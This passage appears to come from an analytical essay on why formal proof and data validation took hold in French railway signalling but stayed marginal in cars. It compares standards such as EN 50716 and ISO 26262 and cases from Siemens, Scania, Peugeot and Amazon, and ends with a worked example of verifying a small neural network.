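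Over 15 years, the manager gains only €50,917 in present value, while society as a whole gains about €7.07 million, nearly all of it from passengers avoiding delays. These figures rest on assumptions, some of which are the project partners' own estimates. But if the figures are even roughly right, most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for the formal methods. The calculation also assumes that suppliers pass on their savings through lower prices, which would give them little reason to change their methods unless they won more orders.

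Most of the 130 specialists in the 2020 expert survey expected a delayed return. According to ter Beek and colleagues, 58.5% said formal methods are profitable in the medium and long term, 12.3% said only in the long term, and 15% said immediately. A delayed return is consistent with a high initial cost, but specialists who have made a career of formal methods are likely to be optimistic about them.

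### Checking the data for each line

A generic proof depends on assumptions about the data. Falampin and colleagues give the example of a stopping-distance calculation that works only if the track's slope is between −5% and +5%. Siemens's engineers included this assumption in the model and used it to complete the proof, so the proof doesn't cover a new line with a slope of 6%. Somebody has to check that every slope in the data is within the range and that the data match the actual track.

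Formal data validation automates this check. Each rule has two main parts. The first selects the relevant items and the second states what must be true of them. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* gives a rule about signals, which in simplified form is:

```
WHERE   signal s is in the territory of interlocking i
VERIFY  s is linked to interlocking i
```

Suppose the data contain three signals:

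| Signal | In the territory of | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | North | North |
| S2 | North | North |
| S3 | South | North |

The tool checks all three and reports S3. If nobody corrected this, the South interlocking might move the points beyond S3 without being able to turn the signal red.

A person could spot this mistake in a table of three signals, but a typical metro in the early 2000s had about 100,000 items of data and 1,000 rules. Even if each rule applied to only 1% of the items, there would be a million checks. Engineers usually needed more than six months to do these by hand, while a computer does them in minutes. The data also kept changing during those months, as measurements of the real equipment replaced the design figures and site tests led to layout changes.

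The comparison leaves out the time needed to write the rules. Most fit on a page, but some run to ten. Independent engineers then have to read each rule and test it on faulty data to show that it catches every kind of error it should. As with a generic proof, the first line takes a lot of work, but later lines can reuse many of the rules. By 2020, engineers had written more than 2,500 rules for metros, and the French national railway's plans for its main lines required another 2,500.

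Siemens's work on the San Juan metro in Puerto Rico shows how much labour automated checking could save and how much it took to set up. Atelier B could not check 80 of the 300 properties because the data were too large, so engineers checked them by hand, which took about one person-month. In July 2008 Siemens sent the models to the University of Düsseldorf, whose researchers had developed a model checker called ProB. They spent five months improving ProB before it could handle the harder model. ProB then checked that model in 17 minutes and found four errors, the same four that Siemens had already found by hand.

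On San Juan, ProB saved labour without finding anything new. On São Paulo line 4, engineers had disabled some properties that crashed Atelier B's prover. ProB could check these properties and found that the data violated some of them, although Siemens concluded that the problem wasn't critical.

Siemens then built a tool around ProB that prepares the checks and collects the results. It reads the data back out of the finished Ada code, so it also catches mistakes made while converting the data into code. The checks for each project took two or three hours instead of two or three days, and Siemens needed its B experts only when a check failed. Engineers could repeat the checks whenever the data changed, and they used ProB on seven successive versions for Paris line 1. In the last of these, 28 of 9,018 checks failed.

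A bug in the checking tool could let wrong data through, so RATP's tool OVADO uses two separate programs. According to Leuschel (2021), predicateB checks the data first and ProB checks them again. As a further safeguard, ProB tries to show that a rule is true and, separately, that it is false. If both attempts succeed, ProB has a bug.

Data validation spread to companies that didn't develop their software with B. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* lists General Electric's tool, used on a metro line in Singapore, and Alstom's, used on more than 20 metro and tram lines. *Type-Safe Validation of XML Railway Data in B* describes a trial with design data from the German railway company Deutsche Bahn. One attraction is that a supplier can check its data without changing how it writes programs. It can also easily see how much time it saves, because it knows how long the manual check took.

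### General Electric and Westrace

General Electric's signalling division adopted formal and semi-formal methods one project at a time. Rizopoulos and colleagues report that it chose Stateflow partly because its engineers already used other tools from the same family. Universities helped, and the division had enough time to experiment before products went on sale. Customers were also pressing for rigorous specifications. The division's engineers later recommended starting with the less formal tasks and moving on to harder ones.

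The General Electric division saved money without proving that its software did what it should. Basile and colleagues report that the combination of model-based tests and static analysis used in Rio cut the cost of unit verification by 70% in two case studies. The figure comes from the company's engineers and their academic partners, and covers only one stage of development. Still, General Electric sold long-lived products in the same market as Siemens and Alstom, so selling such products in that market was not enough alone to make full proof the obvious choice.

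In 2001 Invensys Rail, the maker of the Westrace interlocking, tried to prove that an interlocking met its safety requirements. Pete Duggan, chief engineer at the company, now called Siemens Rail Automation, describes the attempt in Rail Engineer. The requirements were mostly in the heads of experienced signal engineers, and what the engineers had considered clear turned out to be imprecise. The tools also caused difficulties, and the company gave up because it decided the approach wasn't commercially viable.

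It tried again several years later, when a new version of Westrace could hold ten times as much configuration data. The extra data created more opportunities for error and raised the cost of checking each change by hand, so automation would save more. Engineers used tools from Prover Technology to build a prototype for the line between Shrewsbury and Crewe. Once the prototype was set up, the tools generated the interlocking's code and tests and verified the result in less than 40 minutes.

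Besides the growth in data, the tools had improved and engineers had learned to write precise requirements, so it is hard to say which change made the difference. Starting a project still took a lot of labour. On a later metro contract abroad, the company tested the first three versions of the data conventionally and only the fourth entirely with the tool. Duggan reports that proof can catch violations lasting a single cycle of the program, which testers would struggle to notice.

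### Chips and cloud services

Chip makers and cloud providers adopted formal verification even though no safety regulator required it and their products don't stay unchanged for decades. Their experience suggests that regulation and long product life matter less than other parts of the economic explanation.

A chip maker may sell a design for only a few years, but it makes a great many copies and can rarely repair them after sale. Ter Beek and colleagues cite a design error in a chipset for Intel's Sandy Bridge processors that cost an estimated $700 million. A proof that reduced the chance of such an error by one percentage point would be worth $7 million on average. AMD, Arm, IBM and Intel have all used the theorem prover ACL2. Verification, including testing, takes more than half the effort of designing a modern circuit. The main obstacle to wider use of formal methods is a shortage of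 experts.

Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing and storage, *can* patch its software, and does so all the time. Its tool Zelkova checks the policies that determine who may access a customer's data. It can tell a customer, for example, whether anyone outside the company can read a set of files. Zelkova translates the policies into logic and uses solvers to examine every possible request, whereas a tester would have to try requests one at a time. By late 2022, Zelkova and the services built on it were generating over a billion solver queries a day.

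This is much like formal data validation on railways. Amazon pays for the tool once and runs it on a huge number of customers' configurations. It has also made some of its proofs part of its software release routine. For its storage service S3, they run automatically before the ordinary tests whenever developers change the code. With the invented figures from the break-even calculation, a team that released a change every week would recover its extra costs in five weeks.

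Byron Cook, who founded Amazon's automated reasoning group, recalls that many of the company's leaders were sceptical of formal methods in 2016 and changed their minds after successes in areas such as cryptography and storage. He also says that formal methods changed the cost of securing Amazon's products. Cook is describing his own group's work, and Amazon hasn't published a comparison with teams that didn't use proof. But Amazon was under no obligation to use formal methods, and it would be unlikely to keep expanding their use for ten years if it saw no return.

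Proof can therefore pay for itself without long product lifetimes if a supplier sells many copies or changes the product often, and railway suppliers sold many copies. Having few suppliers and long product lifetimes doesn't guarantee that proof will pay for itself. Airliners also come from a handful of manufacturers that sell the same designs for decades, yet Airbus chose between proof and testing for each function according to which was cheaper.

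## Do safety standards and assessors make proof necessary?

No European railway standard requires suppliers to prove their software correct. EN 50128 and its successor EN 50716 highly recommend formal methods at the highest integrity levels, but suppliers can comply without them. The recommendation came after SACEM and line 14, so it can't explain how the practice began. It probably helped by giving suppliers that already used proof some certainty that assessors would accept it.

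### What "highly recommended" means

Both standards list techniques in tables and grade each one for each integrity level. The grades are mandatory, highly recommended, recommended, neutral and not recommended (Fantechi, Ferrari and Gnesi, *Applications of formal methods, modelling and testing strategies for safe software development*). A supplier that leaves out a highly recommended technique must record why.

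Under CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the text of EN 50716, the supplier needs no reasons if it uses an approved combination of techniques. For checking individual software components at SIL 3 and SIL 4, there are two:

| Technique | Grade | First combination | Second combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Highly recommended | Yes | No |
| Static analysis | Highly recommended | No | Yes |
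| Running tests | Mandatory | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring how much code the tests cover | Highly recommended | Yes | Yes |

A supplier can therefore use static analysis in place of proof, and the standard counts design reviews by people as static analysis. The supplier can't use proof in place of tests, at least not as openly as DO-333 allows in aviation. Matra's decision to do no unit testing on line 14's proved software would not fit either combination neatly. However, a note lets suppliers reach the required coverage later, when they test the integrated software. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* reports that certification bodies accept the B process, in which unit and integration tests almost disappear.

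The tables for specification and design are even looser. A project needs only one kind of modelling to satisfy them, and formal methods are one of ten highly recommended kinds, along with data flow diagrams, Petri nets and decision tables. openETCS, a project to write open-source software for trains that use the European control system, planned to reach SIL 4 from an entirely semi-formal model and to add strictly formal models only for some parts.

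Formal proof is also highly recommended for a line's configuration data at SIL 3 and SIL 4, but neither approved combination of techniques includes it. One consists of specifications in tables, functional tests, checklists and design reviews. Suppliers took up formal data validation anyway, because it replaced months of manual checking.

### What EN 50716 changed

EN 50716 appeared in November 2023, and national standards bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards. The list of significant changes in EN 50716 includes new guidance on modelling but doesn't mention formal methods.

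Abu-Alqumsan and Erkkinen write in *Build Railway Applications to EN 50716 with Model-Based Design* that EN 50716 highly recommends formal methods at all four integrity levels, where earlier standards did so only at SIL 3 and SIL 4. They work for MathWorks, which sells Simulink and several verification tools. Their statement is correct for the standard's modelling table, but in the table for checking components, formal proof is still only "recommended" at SIL 1 and SIL 2. The change makes little difference to interlocking and train protection, which are usually SIL 4, where formal methods were already highly recommended.

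MathWorks includes a tool that proves the absence of run-time errors, such as overflows and division by zero, among those suitable for the "formal proof" entry. If an assessor accepts such a proof as sufficient, a supplier can satisfy the entry without proving anything about whether its software does what it is supposed to do.

CENELEC is preparing an amendment to EN 50716. The topics it has listed so far are the scope of the software architecture table, the use of machine learning, and support tools (CENELEC, 2026). Formal methods aren't among them, though the list may grow.

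### Which came first?

*Systematic Evaluation and Usability Analysis of Formal Tools for Railway System Design* (2021) treats EN 50128's recommendation of formal methods as a reason why railways became a traditional place to experiment with them. According to *Software is infrastructure*, however, the successes of formal methods came first and led to the recommendation.

The dates support the second account for the early projects. SACEM entered service in 1989, RATP required B for line 14 in 1995, and the line opened in 1998. EN 50128 appeared in 2001, when Matra was already using B on all its projects. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Railway standards*, the CENELEC railway standards are a variation on IEC 61508, a generic standard for electronic safety systems, and took account of successful experiences including SACEM and line 14.

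Line 14's developers may still have expected a standard to recommend formal proof. *Safety Standards’ Recomendations*, a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, points out that IEC 1508, the forerunner of the generic standard, already "highly recommends" it for SIL 4. But this recommendation can't explain the use of proof in SACEM, whose lead developer had started reading about proof around 1980.

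The way committees write standards helps explain why CENELEC recommended proof without requiring it. Fantechi and colleagues describe a slow negotiation between manufacturers, who want to keep costs down, certification bodies, who care less about cost, and clients, who want both safety and a reasonable price. A new edition typically takes about ten years. Making proof mandatory would have forced the competitors of Siemens and Alstom to retrain their engineers, and those competitors presumably had a say in the standard too.

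The committee also had a technical reason to be cautious. EN 50716 still warns that nobody knows how to prove the absence of faults in reasonably complex safety software, especially faults in its specification and design.

### What an assessor does with a proof

Under EN 50716, either the supplier or the customer appoints the assessor, who must be independent of the project team. The assessor can read all the project's documents, attend tests and ask for more checks. On a project like line 14, with its 27,800 proofs, the assessor can concentrate on what the proofs depend on instead of reading each one, because every proved statement follows from the models if the prover works properly.

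An assessor can compare the formal specification with a description of the problem in ordinary language, which EN 50716 requires next to any formal notation. In the toy braking program, the formula v²/2 ≤ d assumes a braking rate of 1 metre per second per second. An assessor might ask who measured that rate, and whether d is measured from the front of the train or from its antenna. If d is measured from the antenna, and the antenna is 3 metres behind the front, the train can pass its stopping point by 3 metres even though every proof is valid.

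The assessor also needs to know which assumptions the proof depends on, such as the slope limits in Siemens's stopping-distance calculation, and who will make sure they hold.

The rules that engineers added to the prover also need checking, since one false rule can make a false statement provable. Atelier B checks these rules with a second prover and can produce a report on them for the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe. When the second prover fails to prove a rule, an engineer writes out a proof in ordinary language and a third party reviews it, so some of the evidence for a formal proof relies on human review.

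The assessor must also judge whether the team applied each technique correctly and how much of the software it covered. SACEM's proof covered only the main functions, for example, so someone had to decide whether other checks were enough for the rest. Even a complete proof isn't enough for a SIL 4 rating, because the processor can fail while running correct code.

### Who checks the tools?

A proof is less convincing if nobody has checked the software that produced it. EN 50716 sorts tools into three classes according to the damage a fault in them could do:

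| Class | Example in a B project | What a fault in the tool could do |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Text editor | It has no direct effect on the finished program |
| T2 | Prover | It could leave an error undetected |
| T3 | Translator from B to Ada | It could put an error into the program |

For a T2 tool, the supplier has to identify how it might fail and what would prevent or catch the failure. A T3 tool needs evidence that its output is correct or that somebody would notice if it weren't. This evidence can be a record of successful use, validation tests, or a comparison with another tool's output. Line 14's two translators from B to Ada fit the last option, although Matra chose them before the standard existed.

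The railway industry accepts Atelier B's prover because experts reviewed its reasoning engine and core rules, though its developers didn't prove it correct. Some tools do come with a proof. According to *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, the largest program yet developed in B was a T3 tool, a compiler with more than 300,000 lines of generated Ada.

### Why B is a safe choice in France

These rules favour tools with a long history. A supplier that uses Atelier B can point to line 14, the many metros that followed and the reviews by earlier assessors. A supplier that chooses a new prover has to collect such evidence from the beginning. It must also justify every new version of the tool, but can reuse the old version's evidence if the differences are small.

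French certification authorities first dealt with B on SACEM, so assessors there have had an unusually long time to learn it. An assessor who has seen many B projects knows where they go wrong, and a supplier knows what questions to expect. Bonvoisin adds that skilled people were hard to find until the mid-2000s, but that universities now teach formal methods widely and France has several specialist firms.

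A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a new proof tool would save a supplier 10 person-months compared with B. If the assessor rejects the evidence at the end, the supplier will need another 200 person-months to check the software in some other way. With a 1% risk of rejection for B and a 10% risk for the new tool, the expected costs of rejection are

B: 0.01 × 200 = 2 person-months

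New tool: 0.10 × 200 = 20 person-months

The new tool adds 18 person-months of expected cost to save 10, so the supplier sticks with B even if the new tool is better. (Consulting the assessor early, as EN 50716 advises, would reduce the risk.)

This protects B's position against other proof methods more than against testing, because every assessor knows how to judge a test report. Other proof tools can still be accepted. RATP and its suppliers got Prover Technology's tools accepted for Paris interlockings after running them alongside conventional tests on line 3bis, which gave the tools a track record while no one had to rely on them.

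Unfamiliarity can discourage the use of B elsewhere. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* reports that some companies CLEARSY approached objected that they couldn't understand what B delivered. An assessor with the same difficulty would probably ask for more tests, and the supplier would then pay for both proof and testing.

### What happened when a standard did require formal models?

Smart cards are a stronger test of what a standard can do. Makers of bank cards and similar products often have their chips evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international standard for computer security with seven assurance levels. A plus sign after a level means the product also meets some extra requirements. Version 2.3 of the standard required formal methods from level 5+ upwards, and version 3.1 raised the threshold to level 6+.

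The work is to write down a security policy and prove that the card's functional specification obeys it. Suppose a card holds a bank application and a travel pass, and the policy is that the travel pass can never read the bank PIN. One command copies a block of memory into a shared area, and another lets any application read that area. Each command looks harmless, but together they reveal the PIN. If the model has an invariant that the shared area never contains the PIN, nobody can prove the obligation for the copy command.

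CLEARSY used Event-B for several certifications of this kind in France, Germany and Spain, covering products at level 5+ under the old version and level 6+ under the new one. A model for a chip certified in 2008 had 17 levels of refinement. Companies were therefore willing to pay for demanding formal work when a certificate depended on it, and some continued to do so at the higher level after the change.

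*Applying a Formal Method in Industry* says that version 3.1 reduced the need for formal methods, but it doesn't count the formal models made before and after the change. Companies whose customers accepted level 5+ could then leave out the formal model, and many probably did. CLEARSY's circuit-design project with STMicroelectronics failed to find an audience, which also suggests this. The certificates that certification bodies publish could be used to check.

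A chip maker can avoid a requirement in the Common Criteria by aiming for a lower level, if its customers will accept one, but a signalling supplier can't choose SIL 2 for an interlocking to avoid some work, because the level depends on the harm that a failure could cause. If CENELEC had made proof mandatory at SIL 4 in EN 50128, the rule would therefore have affected nearly every interlocking and train protection system that had to comply with the standard.

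### How much can a recommendation explain?

If a recommendation were enough to create a practice, proof should be common wherever standards recommend it. The generic IEC standard covers safety electronics in many industries, and ISO 26262 recommends formal methods for cars. Yet *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* reports that B and Event-B hadn't spread much beyond railways, despite the room that standards had made for them. (IEC (2024) has since published a specification on mathematical and logical techniques for safety software, which is too recent to have had much effect.)

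The recommendation also doesn't explain why the use of formal methods varies within railways. Suppliers across Europe work to the same CENELEC standards, but most of the B work comes from France. Even RATP planned to put the first equipment of a new type of relay interlocking into service at the end of 2016 with traditional verification, and to introduce formal proof by 2019. Since it could plan to start without a proof, the standard clearly didn't require one.

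Standards matter more to people who are already considering formal methods. In the surveys that ter Beek and colleagues combined, respondents ranked easy integration into a CENELEC process among the most important qualities of a tool, along with maturity and ease of learning. EN 50716 requires assessors to accept an approved combination of techniques and check only that the supplier has applied it correctly. Assessors can accept other combinations but don't have to. One of the approved combinations includes formal proof, so a supplier that wants to use proof doesn't have to justify that choice on every project.

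The recommendation therefore explains little about why Matra and Alstom started using B, and somewhat more about why they could easily continue. If CENELEC had left formal methods out of its tables, they would have had to justify B as an unlisted technique each time they used it. They would probably have succeeded, since SACEM and line 14 had entered service before the tables existed.

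## Why did formal methods stay marginal in cars?

Carmakers could buy the same proof tools as signalling suppliers, and their safety standard recommends formal verification for the most critical software. Yet few of them seem to prove that their software does what it should. The best explanation is probably that no customer with RATP's expertise and buying power has insisted on such proofs, though there is little evidence for this. The most detailed account from a vehicle manufacturer comes from Scania, which makes trucks and buses.

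### What ISO 26262 recommends

ISO 26262 adapts the generic IEC safety standard to road vehicles. It grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D (the strictest). To find the level, engineers score a possible failure on three scales: how badly it could injure people (1 to 3), how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for the driver to keep control (1 to 3).

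The standard's grid, which appears in DVCon's *How to Stay Out of the News with ISO26262 Compliant Verification*, amounts to adding the scores. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Steering that locks at motorway speed might score 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. If drivers could easily control the same failure, the total would drop to 8, or ASIL B. Car engineers can therefore count the driver as a safeguard, which the designers of a driverless metro can't.

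The software part of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), grades methods for each level. These are some of its grades for individual software units:

| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-formal design notation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal design notation | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
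| Semi-formal verification | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal verification | Neutral | Neutral | Recommended | Recommended |
| Static code analysis | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Tests based on requirements | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

ISO 26262 lists its verification methods as alternatives. A company has to choose an appropriate combination, justify it, and prefer methods with a higher grade. Even at ASIL D, it can combine semi-formal verification, static analysis and tests without proving anything about what the software does. The standard's examples of semi-formal notations include Simulink and Stateflow, which many car engineers already use.

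EN 50128, the railway software standard, recommends formal proof one step more strongly at its top safety levels than the car standard does. This probably explains little of the difference in use, since signalling suppliers can also leave proof out.

### Eight years of trials at Scania

Scania tried formal verification in six case studies over eight years. Nyberg, Gurov and colleagues concluded in *Formal Verification in Automotive Industry* (2018) that they had "so far failed to introduce formal techniques on a larger scale".

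The form of Scania's software wasn't the main obstacle to formal methods. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) describes a fixed schedule that runs each module every 10 milliseconds. The module typically reads values from a shared database, does its calculations and writes back the results. Its code runs in sequence, without recursion or unbounded loops. Signalling programs work in much the same way, which is partly why they are convenient to prove.

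The most successful trial was on a module for the dual-circuit steering system. The module had 27 written requirements, 14 of which described what it should output for given inputs. The team proved 10 of those 14 with VCC, a tool for C programs, and ran out of time for the other four. The team also found a possible inconsistency between two requirements. The requirements could be drawn as a logic circuit, much like a relay interlocking.

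For this proof, engineers wrote a precondition and a postcondition for the function that starts the module, then worked out matching conditions for the functions it calls. They tried to avoid the second step by copying the called functions into the caller, but after only a few copies VCC sometimes had not finished after hours. With separate conditions for each function, it checked the whole module in 165 seconds.

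Slides on the website of Frama-C put the module at about 1,400 lines of code and the annotations at about 700. That is a lot of writing, but signalling suppliers accept more. The typical metro automatic pilot in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* has about 56,000 lines of specification and intermediate refinement for 45,000 lines of implementation. (The comparison is rough, because Scania's annotations covered only some of the requirements.)

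Verification went worse for a module that calculates torque losses. The team never managed to prove that a sum of several losses stays within a given interval. The code used floating-point arithmetic, which VCC couldn't handle, and the specification was incomplete.

The team also tried model checking on the software that estimates how much fuel is left. Simulink's built-in model checker, Simulink Design Verifier, took between one second and four minutes to check each of seven requirements. Engineers found it easy to use because they could write the requirements as familiar Simulink blocks, but the longer times worried the team because the system was simple. A second model checker, Uppaal, was faster, but engineers had to rebuild the software in an unfamiliar notation that had no fractions, and they didn't get through all the requirements.

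### Requirements that nobody could prove

Poorly written requirements were the only obstacle that appeared with every method Scania tried. When engineers prepared the steering requirements for an automated testing tool, they could express only 21 of 32 in its logic, and they had to reword those extensively. One module had no written requirements.

The team often had to read the code to find out what a requirement meant. Nyberg and colleagues concede that in those cases they may have verified only that the code does what it does. SACEM's certification authorities had the same worry about assertions that engineers wrote from finished code.

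Scania's way of working helped keep formal methods marginal. The company relies on its developers' knowledge more than on documents, and one engineer may gather the requirements and then design, write and test the software. Most of these engineers trained in mechanical engineering, electrical engineering or applied physics. Nyberg and colleagues credit this approach with producing excellent trucks, but it leaves few independent statements of what the software should do.

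In another case study, the team started with a safety goal for the steering system and broke it down into requirements for individual parts. A solver checked at each level that the lower requirements together implied the higher one. The high-level requirements looked simple, but writing them precisely was harder than describing the code.

The study is seriously limited as evidence of what is possible, because master's students did much of the work over several months and none of the people doing the verification were experts in the methods they used. Matra, by contrast, had a contract to deliver proved software and a team to do it. Scania's occasional projects didn't make proof routine, but a well-funded team might have succeeded on the same steering module.

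*Contract Based Program Models for Software Model Checking* (2025) proposes verifying this kind of software by proving that each module meets a contract and then model checking the contracts together with the real scheduling code. Suppose one module sets a warning flag when brake pressure is low, and another turns on a lamp when the flag is set. The lamp comes on in the same cycle if the scheduler runs them in that order, but 10 milliseconds later if it runs them in reverse. The model checker can find this delay without examining the code inside either module. The paper does not yet establish exactly what such a check guarantees when the requirement concerns behaviour over time.

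### Peugeot modelled its cars without proving anything

Peugeot used Event-B to find faults in cars it had already designed. *How to Diagnose a Modern Car with a Formal B Model* (Pouzancre, 2003) explains that technicians had traditionally relied on experience and charts of known failures, but electronics made failures less predictable. The 2009 version of *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, which doesn't name the carmaker, reports that an existing diagnosis system could identify only 40% of faults. In theory, a garage would have had to replace every removable electronic component to fix the rest.

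CLEARSY worked with the maintenance department for five years. Its engineers modelled 52 functions of a car, using the driver's manual, technical documents and diagrams. They also telephoned suppliers to ask how components behaved, especially when they failed. The engineers then extracted tables from the model that linked causes to symptoms, and these became a spreadsheet for locating the faulty part.

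The model had 30,000 lines of B on a single level, and CLEARSY proved nothing about it. Lecomte's earlier *Event driven B* gives 40 functions and about 63,000 lines per car, and puts the effort at tens of person-years. The two sets of figures may cover different stages of the work.

The specification of a car was spread among many people. One manufacturer wouldn't disclose how its device worked internally, and CLEARSY had to abandon some functions, none of which affected safety, because it couldn't find out how they behaved, even by testing the equipment. Devices from independent teams could also interact in ways nobody had intended. In one case, a car could lock its driver inside even though the driver had the key.

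CLEARSY repeated the work on four cars with shared equipment, and modelling the last took a third as long as modelling the first, so part of a formal model can be reused for another car. CLEARSY gave the resulting documentation to Peugeot's design department and told it that garages need such information to maintain modern cars. RATP had paid for formal work before its trains ran, when engineers could still change the design, but Peugeot's maintenance department got involved too late for that.

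### Where the industry does use formal techniques

By a broad definition, formal methods aren't marginal in cars. *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems* reports that the industry has embraced model-based development, in which engineers simulate a design before building it, but warns that simulation can't guarantee a design free of bugs. ISO 26262 recommends static analysis based on abstract interpretation at every ASIL, so a carmaker may well prove that its brake controller is free of overflows and similar errors without proving that it works correctly.

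Semiconductor Engineering's *Formal Verification Becoming Critical to Auto Security, Safety* reports that Bosch and Infineon have used formal verification on their car chips for years.

For software, NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* sets out a process based on SPARK, the language and toolset that Lockheed Martin used on the C-130J. Developers write a unit's requirements as contracts, and a tool proves that the code meets them. They use inspection and testing for requirements they can't state formally. If the code's structure is too complex, they must simplify it or justify it in writing, unless they have proved it. AdaCore has qualified the tools for ASIL D where qualification is needed.

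NVIDIA's process, like Airbus's unit proofs, covers only individual units, and the document doesn't include a count of the units that have gone through it. But the process is good evidence that a supplier can fit proof into ISO 26262 if it wants to.

As late as 2023, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues investigated whether automotive engineers at Bosch would accept formal methods, and whether better explanations would help them understand verification results (*A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*).

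### Which difference from railways matters most?

Other industries share some of Scania's obstacles, so those obstacles can't explain why formal methods spread less in cars than in railways. Gleirscher and Marmsoler found that scalability, skills and education were among the main challenges for users of formal methods in all the industries they surveyed. The explanation has to be something that the successful railway projects had and carmakers lacked.

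The division of work among suppliers may have helped keep formal methods marginal in cars, but it probably isn't the only reason. Cars contain dozens of control units, and *A Critical Analysis of Model-Based Formal Verification Efforts within the Automotive Industry* warns that spreading software among them can cause unwanted interactions. Peugeot's experience shows how hard it is to specify a whole car when other companies hold part of the information. But Scania develops most of its software itself, and proof still didn't become routine there.

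In-house development can even make proof harder. Scania's own software architecture was less general than the industry-wide one that suppliers often have to follow, which made it difficult to verify modules separately and combine the results. A supplier can also spread the cost of proving one component over many carmakers, much as Alstom spreads the cost of proof across its U400 metros. Divided supply is a good explanation for the lack of proofs about whole cars, but not about steering or brake modules.

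The number of variants is a bigger difficulty for formal methods than model changes. Instead of model years, Scania has a single, evolving product line in which some parts, usually software, change every week. Frequent changes can favour proof, as they do at Amazon, and VCC took less than three minutes to verify the steering module. But Scania's mining trucks and city buses are configurations of the same product line, so engineers may have to state a requirement separately for many configurations and keep all the versions consistent.

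Pressure to keep car prices low discourages extra hardware more than it discourages proof. Suppose a verification effort as large as SACEM's takes 100 person-years at €150,000 each, or €15 million. That is €15 per car over a million cars, compared with €300,000 per train over 50 trains. The verification cost per car falls as the company sells more cars, whereas a €15 second processor adds €15 to every car. Still, a carmaker under this pressure won't spend even €15 per car on something that neither its buyers nor its standard requires. Nyberg and colleagues report that managers need strong reasons to approve a new cost, and that evidence of other companies using formal verification would help to persuade them.

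Approval rules for cars differ between markets. In the European Union an authority approves a type of car before sale, while in the United States manufacturers certify their own cars. Users of the B method built a long relationship with one group of assessors in France, but a carmaker can't expect such a relationship to count in every market. Signalling suppliers also sell in countries with different regulators, however, and ISO 26262 is an international standard. Nyberg and colleagues don't include national approval rules in their list of 25 obstacles and favourable factors.

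Open roads are a fundamental difference between automated driving and railway signalling, particularly where the software is trained to recognise what is in camera images, but they matter much less for a steering module or a fuel gauge. Scania's engineers had trouble specifying and proving software whose only inputs were a limited set of signals from the vehicle. They needed better requirements and a tool that could handle floating-point arithmetic, and more predictable roads wouldn't have provided either.

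The car industry also lacked an expert customer. People who buy cars can't judge a proof, and no carmaker is known to have required one from its suppliers, as RATP did from Matra. RATP also dealt with several of the obstacles that later stopped Scania, where the tools were immature, nobody insisted on proof and the requirements were poor. RATP paid for the tools, made proof compulsory and had its own engineers check the specifications.

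This explanation is only moderately more likely than not, because it rests mainly on one truck maker's trials, and carmakers may use proof without publishing about it. *Systematic Evaluation and Usability Analysis of Formal Tools for Railway System Design* also calls adoption by railway companies "rather limited", so carmakers lag behind a few signalling suppliers more than behind the whole railway industry.

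The strongest rival explanation to the lack of a demanding customer is that carmakers lack the long-established rules that signal engineers have. If carmakers can't write good enough requirements, even a determined customer might not get a useful proof. A large fleet operator could test this by paying a supplier to specify a steering or braking module and prove it correct. If the project had enough money and experts but failed because nobody could agree on the requirements, the lack of a demanding customer would no longer be the best explanation.

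## Can what we want from an AI system be specified and proved?

Engineers can prove limits on what an AI system does, such as how much money it may spend. But much of what people want from AI, such as telling the truth or noticing a person on a railway track, has no known formula, so there is nothing precise to prove. Signalling also has a safe state, in which all trains are stopped, but only some AI systems have an equivalent.

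### Proving something about a neural network

A neural network is a long formula containing numbers called parameters. A training program adjusts the parameters until the formula gives good answers on examples. After training, the formula stays fixed, and a tool can prove things about it.

Many networks alternate sums with a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Here is a tiny network with two inputs:

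y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose x₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and engineers want to prove that y is always at least 0.7. The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which calculates the range of each step from the ranges before it. The sum x₁ + x₂ is between 1.3 and 1.7, and the difference x₁ − x₂ is between 0.3 and 0.7. Both are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them. The calculated range for y is therefore 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 to 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4, and the proof fails because 0.6 is below 0.7.

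Yet the property is true. Both ReLUs receive positive numbers, so y is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂), which is 2x₂, and its exact range is 0.8 to 1.2. For y to be 0.6, x₁ would have to be 0.9 in the sum and 1.1 in the difference. Interval arithmetic allows this because it treats the sum and the difference as unrelated.

Better tools express their bounds in terms of the original inputs, so that x₁ cancels out. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes both this method and splitting the problem. If the tool checks x₁ from 0.9 to 1.0 and from 1.0 to 1.1 separately, interval arithmetic gives 0.7 to 1.3 for each half, which proves the property.

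Splitting takes a lot of computation when many ReLUs have inputs that could be either positive or negative, because the tool may have to consider both cases for each one. Thirty such ReLUs give over a billion combinations. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 outputs needs about 4 GB for its parameters, before the tool stores any bounds.

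### What the best tools can prove

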